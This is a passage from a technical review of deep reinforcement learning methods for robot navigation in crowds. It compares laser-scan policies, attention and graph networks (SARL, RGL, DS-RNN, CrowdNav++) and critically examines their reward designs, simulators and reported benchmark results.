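The demonstration shows that the policy can run in real time with cheap sensors and imperfect estimates of where people are. Everett and colleagues take it as evidence that the policy is robust to people who behave unlike its training partners. However, they give no number of runs, success rate, passing distances or travel times for the ground robot, and they did not test another controller in the same setting. In 2018 they left measuring the robot's performance in more complicated environments to future work, and the 2021 paper adds no such measurements. The results of the earlier SA-CADRL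 trial at least included the number of trips, which was ten, and how many people came near the vehicle. For GA3C-CADRL, we can't tell how much of the avoiding the robot did and how much the pedestrians did.

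## Learning directly from laser scans

GA3C-CADRL chooses its actions from a list of nearby people, which a separate program compiles from the robot's sensor readings. If that program misses someone, the policy can't take them into account. In *Towards Optimally Decentralized Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Long, Fan and colleagues (2017) instead trained a policy on the raw readings of a laser scanner. They developed it for groups of robots, and some of the same researchers later tried it among people.

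### From 1,536 distances to a velocity

A laser scanner, or lidar, sweeps a beam through a horizontal plane and measures the distance to whatever the beam hits. The simulated scanner in Long and colleagues' system has a range of 4 m and takes 512 readings across the 180 degrees ahead of the robot. The policy receives the last three scans (1,536 distances), the distance and direction of the goal, and the robot's own velocity. A single scan shows where things are, but detecting movement requires comparing scans. At ten scans per second, a person walking at 1.2 m/s moves 24 cm between the first scan and the third.

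The first two layers of the network are convolutional. Each slides 32 small filters along the scan, combining a few neighbouring readings at a time. A filter uses the same weights at every angle, so what the network learns about an edge on the left also helps it recognise one on the right. A layer of 256 units condenses the result. The program then adds the goal and the velocity, and a final layer of 128 units feeds two outputs: a forward speed of up to 1 m/s and a turning speed of up to 1 rad/s in either direction. The robot can't reverse, because the scanner doesn't cover the area behind it.

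### A reward without a comfort distance

At each step, the robot's reward is the sum of these terms:

- 15 for coming within 0.1 m of the goal
- a progress reward of 2.5 per metre
- −15 for a collision
- −0.1 times the turning speed, if that speed is above 0.7 rad/s

A robot that drives straight at its goal at 1 m/s receives a reward of 0.25 per step of 0.1 s. The penalty for a collision equals the reward for 6 m of progress. Turning at full speed carries a penalty of 0.1 per step, which discourages weaving but is small enough to allow a necessary swerve.

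None of these terms penalises a close pass, so a robot earns the same reward for passing 1 cm from another as for passing 1 m away. It learns to leave only as much of a gap as it needs to avoid collisions. That may be acceptable among robots, but people would probably mind.

### Training 58 robots with one policy

All the robots run the same policy, and PPO trains it on their pooled experience. Each round collects about 8,000 steps across all the robots, then updates the policy while limiting how much it can change. Training took about 600 rounds and 12 hours, for a total of roughly 4.8 million steps, or 133 hours of driving.

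The first stage had 20 robots in open space with random starts and goals. The second had 58 robots in seven scenarios, some of them with walls and obstacles. Training in two stages led to higher rewards than starting with all the scenarios at once. The second stage was also necessary for tight spaces. Only the policy from the second stage could get two groups of robots to swap places through a narrow corridor.

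Long and colleagues compared the policy with NH-ORCA, a version of ORCA for robots that cannot move sideways. The robots started evenly spaced on a circle and had to reach the opposite side. NH-ORCA received the exact positions and velocities of all robots, while the learned policy received only its laser scans. Fan, Long and colleagues (2018) repeated the test in *Fully Distributed Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance via Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The table gives the percentage of robots that reached their goals in the 2017 test and the average extra time in both tests.

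| Robots | NH-ORCA, success | Learned policy, success | NH-ORCA, extra time | Learned policy, 2017 | Learned policy, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 0.62 s | 0.15 s | 0.32 s |
| 8 | 92.5 | 100 | 1.07 s | 0.23 s | 0.51 s |
| 12 | 90.0 | 100 | 0.77 s | 0.27 s | 0.62 s |
| 15 | 80.7 | 100 | 1.75 s | 0.35 s | 0.49 s |
| 20 | 78.0 | 96.5 | 1.80 s | 0.51 s | 0.78 s |

The learned policy did better than NH-ORCA in both years, but its extra times were 1.4 to 3 times as long in 2018 as in 2017, while NH-ORCA's figures stayed the same. Fan and colleagues may have retrained the policy, in which case the result depends a good deal on the training run.

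As in the CADRL tests, every robot followed the same rule. Training included no uncooperative robots. Long and colleagues show six robots avoiding two that drove straight ahead at a fixed speed, but only in a single illustrated run.

### Walls and people in one channel

Scans show walls, furniture and people in the same way, so one policy can avoid all of them, whereas SA-CADRL needed a separate planner for walls. A scan-based robot also has no tracker that could fail. Long and colleagues argue that the detection and tracking in SA-CADRL's vehicle take a lot of computing and make the system more sensitive to perception errors.

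Everett and colleagues argue for tracking people. They describe a robot and three neighbours with 24 numbers, compared with 1,536 distances in three scans, and a smaller input makes learning faster. Engineers can also replace the sensors without retraining the policy, and can trace a bad decision to its source, for example by checking whether the person was on the list of tracked people.

A scan-based policy also has trouble telling a person standing still from a pillar, because the two can look much the same in a scan. The simulator distinguishes people from obstacles, so a designer could penalise the robot only for passing close to people. But the policy can act on this difference only if it shows in the scans. Otherwise, a robot that gives people plenty of room will keep the same distance from walls, and may then not enter a narrow corridor.

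The simulated scans also have to resemble real ones. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* criticises earlier scan-based systems for modelling pedestrians as discs, when a scanner near the floor detects pairs of legs. At a distance of 2 m, a disc with a radius of 0.3 m would fill about 49 neighbouring readings of Long and colleagues' scanner, while two legs, each 12 cm wide, would fill about 10 readings each, with a gap between them that may show the wall behind. As a person walks, one leg is almost still while the other swings forward, so the legs don't move at the same speed as the body. Training on discs never exposes a policy to this pattern. *A Review of Mobile Robot Motion Planning Methods* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2021) lists the pre-processing of lidar data and the gap between simulation and reality among the field's open problems.

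### Into the canteen and the market

Fan and colleagues found that the learned policy was weak in some easy situations. A robot in open space might drive in a curve, or wander around its goal instead of stopping there. The policy also collided more often in the real world than in simulation. They therefore let the robot switch between three controllers, depending on the shortest distance in the current scan:

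1. If this distance is greater than a safe radius, or greater than the distance to the goal, a conventional controller steers straight for the goal.
2. If it is below a smaller risk radius, a cautious version of the policy takes over. It stops the robot if it is moving faster than 0.5 m/s. Otherwise it divides all the readings by 1.25, so that obstacles seem closer than they are, and limits the speed to 0.5 m/s.
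3. In all other cases, the learned policy steers as usual.

The paper gives the safe radius as 0.1 and the risk radius as 0.8, but these values are almost certainly swapped. With the printed values, the robot would head straight for its goal until something was within 0.1 m, and the third case would never occur.

With this arrangement, all 20 robots in the circle test reached their goals in every run, compared with 98.3 per cent for the learned policy alone. In other simulations, collisions increased sharply when the robots chose an action fewer than three times a second.

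Fan and colleagues tested four kinds of robot among people, in places such as a canteen, a farmers' market and a street. The robots, which included a TurtleBot and a motorised shopping cart, had top speeds of 0.4 to 0.7 m/s. They did not track people or predict their movements, and their training had not included pedestrians. Fan and colleagues report that the TurtleBot avoided people safely, even when curious passers-by suddenly blocked its way. They also say that it sped up and slowed down abruptly among dense obstacles, which they attribute to an objective that rewards only fast arrival.

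These trials show that a policy trained only on simulated robots can work among people, at least at low speed. We can't tell how reliably, because the paper gives no number of runs, success rate or passing distances for the crowd trials, and no results for another controller in the same places. The robot also had help from a person who carried a radio tag as its goal and led it through the crowd, since people who make way for a pedestrian also clear some space for whatever follows. In a separate warehouse test, where robots shared the floor with people, the system ran for more than thirty minutes without a fault.

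### Why a larger robot crashed

Everett and colleagues tested the scan-based policy in 100 random cases per setting, with all agents running the same policy in an 8 m square. The table gives the percentage of cases that ended in a collision and, in brackets, the percentage in which an agent got stuck.

| Agents | Radius | Scan-based policy | GA3C-CADRL | ORCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 m | 0 (3) | 0 (0) | 4 (0) |
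| 4 | 0.2 m | 8 (6) | 0 (0) | 7 (0) |
| 2 | 0.5 m | 23 (0) | 0 (0) | 4 (0) |
| 4 | 0.5 m | 69 (2) | 1 (0) | 9 (3) |

Everett and colleagues conclude that the scan-based policy does not generalize to agents of other sizes. This is unsurprising because Fan and colleagues trained it on robots with a radius of 0.12 m, and the network has no input for the robot's own size. If it has learned that an obstacle 0.3 m from the robot's centre leaves enough room, a robot with a radius of 0.12 m has 0.18 m to spare, but one with a radius of 0.5 m has already collided. GA3C-CADRL, by contrast, receives every agent's radius as an input.

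The other possible explanation is that the policy they tested was a poor copy. It was a reimplementation with the same network, reward and training settings as the original, and Everett and colleagues state that it performed worse than the original paper reported. Even with a radius of 0.2 m, 14 per cent of the four-agent cases failed, while all of Long and colleagues' robots succeeded in their four-robot test. Fan and colleagues' own system also did better with larger robots. With ten robots of 0.24 m radius in a 7 m square, only about 3 per cent of the robots failed, although that system included the cautious controller.

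Both explanations are probably partly right. A poor copy could explain the failures at 0.2 m, but not the rise in collisions from 8 per cent at that size to 69 per cent at 0.5 m, because the policy was the same at both sizes. The original might have done better at 0.5 m, but Fan and colleagues tested only up to 0.36 m, and found more collisions with larger robots. The test therefore shows that a scan-based policy needs to be trained for its robot's size. It is weaker evidence against using scans as an input, because the other methods also received exact positions and velocities.

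### Corridors and doorways

Scans are most useful indoors, where walls limit how a robot can avoid people. In *Robot Navigation in Constrained Pedestrian Environments using Reinforcement Learning*, Pérez-D'Arpino, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a policy for such spaces. It receives a single scan of 128 distances, the goal's position, and six waypoints from a planner that has a map of the building. The planner chooses the route, and the policy avoids people and obstacles along it. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision, with a small penalty at every step and additional rewards for approaching and reaching waypoints.

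Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues trained the policy for 200,000 steps in simple layouts, then tested it in a more complex one with corridors, doors, obstacles and six pedestrians. Policies trained in only one layout succeeded in 70 or 80 per cent of runs, and mostly failed by hitting walls. The choice of training layouts mattered more than their number. A policy trained on a corridor, a doorway and a crossing succeeded in 96 per cent of runs, while another trained in three layouts without that doorway or crossing succeeded in only 78 per cent.

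They also compared the best policy with the standard planner in ROS, a widely used software framework for robots, as the number of pedestrians grew. All figures are percentages of runs.

| Pedestrians | Policy, success | Policy, hit a pedestrian | Planner, success | Planner, hit a pedestrian | Planner, timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.0 | 2.0 | 90.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| 8 | 88.5 | 10.0 | 74.0 | 1.0 | 23.0 |
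| 12 | 88.0 | 11.5 | 70.3 | 1.3 | 25.7 |
| 16 | 80.5 | 19.0 | 62.0 | 1.0 | 35.0 |

The policy never ran out of time, but with 16 pedestrians it hit someone in almost one run in five. The planner often froze but hardly ever hit anyone. The policy clearly has the better success rate, but most people would rather share a corridor with the planner. Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues note that a real robot could have an additional safety stop. This would prevent some collisions but would probably cause some timeouts. Small differences in the table mean little, since the same policy scored 98 per cent in one test with four pedestrians and 93.5 per cent in another with the same layout.

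These collisions happened even though the robot was visible to the ORCA pedestrians, which steered to avoid it. The pedestrians had a preferred speed of 2 m/s, well above normal walking pace and twice the robot's top speed, which left the robot less time to react.

Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues found that adding pedestrians' coordinates or earlier scans to the input did not significantly improve the results. In an open circle with ORCA pedestrians, their policy had a 100 per cent success rate, the same as SARL, which receives pedestrians' positions. These results suggest that a robot can do without tracking, but this may be partly because the pedestrians cooperate. A single scan does not show which way anyone is walking, and a robot can manage without this information more easily if everyone else is already steering around it. The researchers expect the extra inputs to become useful once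 a robot has to predict people's movements or respect their preferences.

ORCA pedestrians also cope badly with corners and goals they cannot see. Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues therefore had to choose start and end points that ORCA could connect. This was harder in digital models of real buildings, where people have reasons to go from one room to another. The policy succeeded in 77 per cent of runs in a supermarket and 66 per cent in an apartment. The researchers expect that better pedestrian simulation would improve the robot's performance without any change to the method. They did not test this, and they ran all their experiments in simulation.

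### Mixed inputs and recorded scans

Some recent systems combine the two kinds of input. The robot in *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026) has a map of where it can walk and a list of tracked pedestrians. The map relies on a depth camera because a laser scanner can't tell pavement from grass. To reduce false alarms, the program adds someone to the list only when both the camera and the laser scanner detect them, then tracks them by laser alone. It therefore doesn't add people who approach from outside the camera's view.

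Other methods keep the list but require less tracking. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) uses a program that finds people in laser scans and outputs only their positions, not their velocities. The robot crossed an exhibition hall among moving visitors without a collision. The paper describes this run as a check that the input works on a real robot, not as evidence that the policy is better than others. *LiDAR-based Crowd Navigation with Visible Edge Group Representation* (2026) describes a group of people by three points on its visible edge, which it can calculate from the scan without separating the individuals.

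A direct fix for unrealistic simulated scans is to train on real ones. *Don't Risk It!* (2026) uses about 750,000 samples from roughly 80 hours of recorded robot drives, and another 500,000 from a simulator with social force pedestrians. The recordings contain real legs and sensor noise. But the people in them reacted to what the robot actually did, so the designers still depend on the simulator to show how people would respond to a different action.

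It is still hard to say which input is better, because comparisons often give one policy more information than the other. In the tests of *Don't Risk It!*, with 35 and 45 simulated pedestrians, the new policy has only its scans, while DRL-VO, the policy it is compared with, receives the pedestrians' states from the simulator. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* uses a fairer design. All policies start from the same raw scans, and those that need a list of people get it from the new system's perception module, which passes on detections with a confidence above 0.5. The tracking-based policies therefore receive input with missed people and false alarms, as they would on a real robot. However, they were not trained with this module, so its particular errors may still put them at a disadvantage.

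## SARL and its successors: attention and graph networks

Like GA3C-CADRL, SARL takes a list of tracked people as its input. GA3C-CADRL processes them in order of distance, on the assumption that the nearest person matters most. Chen and colleagues in Lausanne objected that speed and direction matter too, so SARL, their 2018 network, learns how much weight to give each person, a mechanism called attention. They also wanted the robot to anticipate how people affect one another, since someone who steps aside for a second person may step into the robot's path.

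### How the network weighs people

SARL (social attention reinforcement learning) is a value-based method like CADRL. The full version, LM-SARL, adds a local map of the people around each person. It calculates a value in six steps:

1. The program describes the robot by five numbers, s, and each person i by the same seven as GA3C-CADRL, w_i.
2. It draws a map M_i around each person, a 4 × 4 grid of cells with 1 m sides. Each cell holds three numbers: the summed velocities of the people in it, in two directions, and how many there are.
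3. One small network turns all this into an embedding of 100 numbers, e_i = φ(s, w_i, M_i). Another condenses the embedding into 50 features of the encounter, h_i = ψ(e_i).
4. A third network gives each person an attention score, α_i = a(e_i, e_m), where e_m is the average of all the embeddings. The score therefore depends on who else is there.
5. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the program uses them to form a weighted sum of the features:

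   weight_i = exp(α_i) / Σ_j exp(α_j)  and  c = Σ_i weight_i · h_i

6. A final network estimates the value from the robot's state and this summary, V = f(s, c).

As with SA-CADRL's max pooling, the order of the list does not matter. The summary always has 50 numbers.

In an invented example, the robot starts at (0, 0) and drives along the x-axis at 1 m/s. Everyone has a radius of 0.3 m. The last two columns follow one of the 50 features.

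| Person | Position (m) | Velocity (m/s) | Score | Weight | Feature | Weight × feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.0, 0.5) | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| B | (2.5, 1.8) | (0, −1) | 2.0 | 0.74 | 0.9 | 0.66 |
| C | (4.5, −2.0) | (1, 0) | 0.0 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

The summary's value for this feature is 0.75, and most of it comes from person B. Person A is nearer but walks in the same direction and at the same speed as the robot, while B will collide with the robot in about two seconds if neither reacts.

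B will also collide with A in about one second, so at least one of them will probably change course. B's map shows this, because the cell that contains A holds the numbers 1, 0 and 1 (A's velocity and a count of one person). Plain SARL has no map, so B's features would be the same if A were not there. Using the map takes less computation than comparing every pair of people, but it loses some detail. For example, if two people in the same cell walk in opposite directions, their velocities cancel out.

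### Five pedestrians on a circle

The Lausanne group released its simulator, CrowdNav, together with SARL. Pedestrians start at random points on a circle 4 m in radius and head for the opposite side, so they all meet near the middle. They follow ORCA, with settings that vary from person to person. The robot can immediately move in any direction and chooses from 80 velocities (5 speeds in each of 16 headings).

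The network first imitated 3,000 ORCA runs, then trained for 10,000 episodes, which took about 10 hours on a desktop processor. The Lausanne group tested five methods on 500 random cases, with the robot either invisible or visible to the pedestrians. All figures except the times are percentages.

| Method | Invisible: success | Invisible: collisions | Invisible: time | Visible: success | Visible: collisions | Visible: time | Visible: time within 0.2 m |
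|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 43 | 57 | 10.86 s | 99 | 0 | 12.29 s | 0 |
| CADRL | 78 | 22 | 10.80 s | 94 | 3 | 10.82 s | 10 |
| LSTM-RL | 95 | 3 | 11.82 s | 98 | 2 | 11.29 s | 5 |
| SARL | 100 | 0 | 10.55 s | 99 | 1 | 10.58 s | 2 |
| LM-SARL | 100 | 0 | 10.46 s | 100 | 0 | 10.59 s | 3 |

The four learned methods differ mainly in how they combine information about pedestrians. LSTM-RL processes pedestrians one at a time, as GA3C-CADRL does, but it is a value-based method with different inputs, so its results don't represent GA3C-CADRL's. ORCA's success rate more than doubles in the visible setting, where pedestrians also avoid the robot. It also keeps its distance from them in this setting, because the Lausanne group enlarged its radius by 0.1 m.

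The test leaves almost no room for improvement. The local maps were half of the paper's argument, yet they saved only 0.09 s in the invisible setting and nothing in the visible one. A perfect score over 500 cases also does not rule out occasional failures, since a policy that failed once in every 170 runs on average would still achieve one about 5 per cent of the time. All the cases have the same layout, with five pedestrians crossing one circle.

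The maps made a clearer difference in a single crowded scene, where SARL slowed down and waited while LM-SARL turned to pass behind two people. The Lausanne group also ran the policy on a Segway robot, but the paper's only evidence from that trial is a link to a video.

### Relational graph learning

SARL was originally trained with access to the true next configuration. In *Relational Graph Learning for Crowd Navigation*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2019) retrained LM-SARL on the assumption that everyone keeps their current velocity, and its success rate with an invisible robot was 90 per cent instead of 100. The lost information is probably the main reason, but the rewards also differed, because the Lausanne group had removed the comfort penalty for its invisible test and Chen, Hu and colleagues kept it.

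Their own method, RGL, replaces the local maps with a graph in which the robot and every pedestrian are nodes. The network calculates how strongly each pair is related:

A = softmax(X · W_a · Xᵀ)

Here X has one row of features for each agent, and W_a is a matrix that the network learns. With five pedestrians and a robot, A is a 6 × 6 table. Each row adds up to 1 and gives the weights of all six agents for one of them. A graph convolution then updates everyone's features at once:

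H_new = σ(A · H · W) + H

where H starts out as X, W is another learned matrix and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Each agent keeps its old features and adds a weighted mixture of everyone's. RGL does this twice. In the example above, the first update adds information about A to B's features, and the second passes the result on to the robot.

A second graph network predicts where the pedestrians will be after the next step. The robot can then plan two steps ahead by taking the two most promising velocities, predicting the crowd's response to each and repeating the search from there. Chen, Hu and colleagues trained each policy five times and tested it on 500 cases in which the robot was invisible to the pedestrians.

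| Policy | Success | Collisions | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-SARL, constant velocity | 90% | 9% | 3.15 s |
| RGL, constant velocity | 92% | 4% | 2.35 s |
| RGL, learned prediction, one step | 93% | 3% | 2.15 s |
| RGL, learned prediction, two steps | 96% | 2% | 1.86 s |

Success rates varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so neighbouring rows could easily differ by chance, but the gap between the first and last rows is too large to be chance. The graph alone more than halved the collisions, but it seems to have turned some of them into timeouts, since runs that ended in neither success nor collision rose from 1 to 4 per cent.

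Planning two steps ahead also changes how the robot weighs comfort. In one scene, a pedestrian stood close to the goal. The one-step planner turned away because the next step would have brought a comfort penalty. The two-step planner drove on because its lookahead included the reward for arriving, which outweighed the penalty. This keeps the robot from freezing but makes the person near the goal less comfortable.

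The prediction network was trained and tested on the same kind of ORCA pedestrians, so its advantage over constant-velocity prediction may be smaller among real people.

### DS-RNN: edges over space and time

SARL and RGL look at one moment at a time. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Structural-RNN for Robot Crowd Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the robot a memory. In their graph, a spatial edge connects the robot to each person, and a temporal edge connects the robot to itself at the previous step. Three recurrent networks process them:

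1. The first reads each person's position relative to the robot and updates a separate memory for that person.
2. The second reads the robot's own velocity and keeps a memory of how it has been moving.
3. An attention module compares the two kinds of memory, gives each person a weight and forms the weighted sum. The third network combines this sum with the robot's state and outputs an action and a value.

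DS-RNN does not receive people's velocities or sizes, which are hard to measure on a real robot, but it can work out velocities from successive positions.

The training is model-free, which means the robot picks actions directly, as in GA3C-CADRL. Liu and colleagues also left out the imitation phase, because they believe that policies that start by copying ORCA keep its faults. This was feasible partly because the reward is dense. The robot gains 10 for arriving and 2 for each metre of progress, and loses 20 for a collision. They trained the policy with PPO for 10 million steps.

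The tests covered six settings, with 500 cases each and pedestrians who ignored the robot. Three settings had five pedestrians and a robot with a limited or full field of view. The others had 10 to 20 people, some of whom stood together in groups. In all six, DS-RNN succeeded more often than an attention network with a single recurrent layer, which Liu and colleagues trained in the same way. With 20 people, DS-RNN took 15.5 s on average to reach the goal, compared with 25.6 s for that network and 16.4 s for RGL. RGL was faster in the other five settings, but the averages cover only successful runs, and RGL often ran out of time in the larger crowds.

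The comparison with older policies probably overstates DS-RNN's advantage. Liu and colleagues retrained those policies with the new reward but otherwise followed the original papers, whose settings may not suit that reward. With a full field of view and five pedestrians, the retrained CADRL needed 33.5 s, while ORCA needed 10.4 s. In the Lausanne tests with an invisible robot, CADRL and ORCA were equally fast.

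### Feeding in predicted paths

In 2020, Liu and colleagues also tried a graph with edges between people, but left those edges out because performance was about the same without them. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2022) restored them in *Intention Aware Robot Crowd Navigation with Attention-Based Interaction Graph*. They explain that earlier tests used sparse crowds, or dense ones in which most people stood still, so interactions between people hardly mattered. Their new simulator puts up to 20 moving pedestrians in a 12 m square and gives them each a new goal when they reach their current one. The robot sees 5 m in every direction, and the pedestrians do not react to it. Later papers call both the simulator and the policy CrowdNav++.

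Liu and colleagues' policy has two attention modules, one that models how people influence one another and one that models how they influence the robot. They keep the modules separate because the robot controls its own movements but not other people's. A recurrent network then adds memory.

The larger change is that a separate program predicts each person's path over the next few steps. The predictions enter the network as extra inputs and also determine a penalty:

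r_pred = the lowest value of −20 / 2^k, over all people and all steps k at which the robot overlaps a predicted position

The robot loses 10 points of reward, as much as it earns by reaching its goal, if it is where someone will be one step later. It loses 2.5 if the person will get there in three steps. This penalty replaces the fixed comfort distance and covers the space people are walking into, which discourages the robot from cutting in front of them.

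The table shows the results for 20 pedestrians. The last row comes from *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (Li and Garcke, 2026), which quotes the original figures for the version that assumes constant velocity. The intrusion rate measures how often the robot enters people's personal space.

| Policy | Success | Intrusion rate |
|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 69% | 19.6% |
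| DS-RNN | 64% | 23.9% |
| New network, no predictions | 67% | 16.1% |
| New network, constant-velocity predictions | 87% | 7.0% |

The new graph network on its own raised the success rate by only 3 points over DS-RNN and still did slightly worse than ORCA. Most of the progress came from the predictions, which added 20 points even though they simply assume that everyone keeps walking straight. The predictions affect both the input and the reward, and these figures do not show which of the two matters more.

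### What an attention weight tells

Attention weights are easy to plot, but they may not explain the robot's choices. In a five-pedestrian scene shown by the Lausanne group, LM-SARL gives the highest score to the person most likely to come close in the next few steps, ahead of the person who is currently nearest. A nearby pedestrian who is walking away gets a low score. These scores are sensible and show that the network has learned more than a rule about distance.

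A weight measures how much one person's features contribute to the summary of the crowd, but not how the summary affects the robot's action. The last network's output may not depend on a feature with a large weight, and the robot could brake, turn or drive on with the same weight of 0.74 on person B. The weights are also relative, so they cannot show whether anyone is dangerously close. Lowering all three scores in the example by 5 would leave the weights unchanged.

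SARL's attention weights are even harder to interpret because the network rates the next configuration for each of the 80 velocities separately, with a different set of weights each time. A single set drawn over the current scene therefore cannot explain why one velocity scored higher than another. In LM-SARL and RGL, one pedestrian's features also contain information about others, so a large weight on that pedestrian may be due to someone else.

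Attention weights from different networks are not on a common scale. DS-RNN multiplies its scores by the number of people before applying the softmax, so if two people's scores differ by 0.2, one weight is 2.7 times the other in a crowd of 5 and 55 times the other in a crowd of 20.

*Robot Navigation in Crowds by Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) learns its attention weights from the gaze of people doing a navigation task. These weights are easier to understand because they indicate whom a person would look at. But people may look at someone for reasons that have little to do with where they walk next. Deleting a person from the input and checking whether the robot chooses a different velocity is a better test of whether that person influenced the robot.

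### Attention policies in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies tend to keep attention to process the crowd and change something else. Zhou and colleagues, whose curvature penalty came up earlier, used the 2022 attention graph with a CADRL-style reward and compared it with ORCA. With 20 pedestrians, the policy without the curvature penalty succeeded in 87.0 per cent of runs and ORCA in 74.4 per cent. With five pedestrians, the policy trained for that crowd size without the penalty succeeded in 92.9 per cent of runs, compared with 95.7 per cent for ORCA, and collided more often. Adding the penalty raised its success rate to 97.0 per cent.

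Li and Garcke found that nothing in CrowdNav++ stops the robot from leaving the 12 m square, so it can drive around the crowd and still count as successful. They added walls, counted contact with them as a collision, and retrained the learned policies. Their own policy is a diffusion policy that still uses attention. It plans five velocities, covering 1.25 s, by starting from random noise and refining it step by step. The robot carries out the first velocity and then replans.

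| Policy | Success without walls | Share of successes that left the square | Success with walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 69.0% | 31.8% | 47.0% |
| CrowdNav++ | 87.0% | 16.1% | 74.5% |
| Diffusion, one velocity | 86.2% | 18.7% | 73.7% |
| Diffusion, five velocities | 90.6% | 19.8% | 84.7% |

Without the runs that left the square, CrowdNav++ would have succeeded in about 73 per cent of cases, close to its result with walls, so retraining hardly helped it get through the crowd. The five-velocity policy would also have fallen to about 73 per cent, but after retraining it reached 84.7 per cent. The version that generates a single velocity did no better than CrowdNav++, so the gain comes from planning several steps together and not from diffusion itself. The paper's table puts the five-velocity policy 10.2 percentage points ahead of CrowdNav++, although the text gives 11.7. Li and Garcke ran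 these tests only in simulation, with pedestrians who never react to the robot, and their policy needs more computing time per decision than one that outputs a single action directly.

Kabir and Mysorewala name inconsistent evaluation as one of the field's main problems, and ORCA's results show how serious it is. In every test below, the pedestrians ignored the robot.

| Test | Crowd | ORCA, success | Attention policy, success |
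|---|---|---|---|
| SARL, 2018 | 5 people crossing a 4 m circle | 43% | 100% |
| RGL, 2019 | 5 people crossing a 4 m circle | 43% | 90% (LM-SARL) |
| CrowdNav++, 2022 | up to 20 people in a 12 m square | 69% | 87.0% |
| Curvature study, 2025 | 5 people on a 4 m circle, with new goals on arrival | 95.7% | 92.9% |
| Curvature study, 2025 | 20 people on a 6 m circle, with new goals on arrival | 74.4% | 87.0% |
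| CrowdNav++ with walls, 2026 | 20 people in a 12 m square | 47.0% | 74.5% |

ORCA is a fixed rule, yet among five pedestrians on a circle of the same size it succeeded in 43 per cent of runs in one study and 95.7 per cent in another. The new goals may explain part of the difference, because they spread people out, whereas in the original test everyone reaches the middle at about the same time. The studies may also have used different safety margins for ORCA. Even the two results of 87.0 per cent for attention policies come from different layouts and rewards. A success rate therefore means little without ORCA's result from the same test. The attention policies' success rates range from 57 percentage points above ORCA's in the 2018 test to 3 points below it in the five-person test of 2025.

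## What policies learn from pedestrians who always yield or never react

In most tests of attention policies, the pedestrians ignored the robot. Many researchers choose this setting because a robot that trains among pedestrians who make way can come to depend on them moving aside. With a policy that is optimal in the simulator, the robot may still drive into people who keep walking.

### CADRL agents that left the avoiding to others

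Chen and colleagues reported in 2016 that, without a correction, a CADRL agent would often drive straight towards its goal and leave the other agent to get out of the way.

In self-play, such behaviour can sustain itself. If one agent always goes straight in a certain configuration, the other does best by reliably making way, which in turn makes going straight the best choice for the first. Both agents run the same network, but it can learn both roles because the agents approach from different positions and may differ in size and speed.

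The correction compares how much time the two agents lost. If one lost under 1 s and the other lost over 2 s, the program subtracts 0.1 from the value the network learns for the agent that lost less time. Chen and colleagues call this correction crucial, but they don't report how often agents drove straight with and without it.

### When driving straight pays

An invented example shows how the best choice depends on the pedestrians. A robot can drive straight to its goal in 8 s or swerve around a crossing pedestrian and arrive in 9 s. If it drives straight and the pedestrian does not yield, they collide after 4 s, which costs 0.25. With a discount factor of 0.9 per second, the three outcomes have these values:

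- Swerving: 0.9⁹ = 0.387
- Driving straight, and the pedestrian yields: 0.9⁸ = 0.430
- Driving straight, and the pedestrian does not yield: −0.25 × 0.9⁴ = −0.164

If p is the probability that the pedestrian yields, driving straight is the better choice when

0.430p − 0.164(1 − p) > 0.387

which means that p has to be above about 93 per cent.

| Pedestrians who yield | Value of driving straight | Value of swerving | Collisions per 100 encounters when driving straight |
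|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.430 | 0.387 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.401 | 0.387 | 5 |
| 90% | 0.371 | 0.387 | 10 |
| 80% | 0.312 | 0.387 | 20 |
| 50% | 0.133 | 0.387 | 50 |

In a simulator where everyone yields, the robot learns to drive straight. If only 80 per cent of real people yield, driving straight leads to a collision in one encounter out of five, a risk the training runs would not have revealed. The share of people who must yield for driving straight to be the better choice depends on the discount factor. At 0.97 per second, it rises to about 98 per cent, because a one-second delay then reduces the return by less.

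The example assumes that the robot commits at the start. A real robot could still brake once the pedestrian is clearly not yielding. But if everyone in training yielded, the robot will rarely have been close to someone who was still walking towards it, so its policy for that situation is probably poor.

Even if everyone yields, CADRL's deduction makes swerving the better choice when making way delays the pedestrian by more than 2 s, because it lowers the value of driving straight from 0.430 to 0.330. The robot would then accept a detour of up to about 2.5 s. If making way delays the pedestrian by only 1.5 s, the deduction does not apply, and the robot drives straight, saving itself 1 s while delaying the pedestrian by 1.5 s.

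The deduction therefore makes the robot more considerate towards partners who yield, but it doesn't add any partners who refuse to.

### Making the robot invisible

The common remedy is to make the robot invisible to the simulated pedestrians during training, so they never react to it. In the example, p is then zero and driving straight has a value of −0.164, so the robot learns to avoid pedestrians itself.

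In the FAPL study, Wang and colleagues say they made the robot invisible to the simulated pedestrians so that it would not learn to force everyone to yield. They cite the SARL paper as the precedent, but Chen and colleagues in Lausanne, who wrote it, used the setting for a different reason. They wanted a clean test of how well a network anticipates people when the robot's movements do not affect them, and they described the setting where pedestrians can see the robot as more realistic.

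Later papers give the same reason as the FAPL study. In their 2025 study of path curvature, Zhou and colleagues used an invisible robot to prevent overly aggressive behaviour. Li and Garcke point out that a robot cannot exploit the cooperation of people who never react to it. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) adds that some real pedestrians ignore robots, for example because they are looking at their phones.

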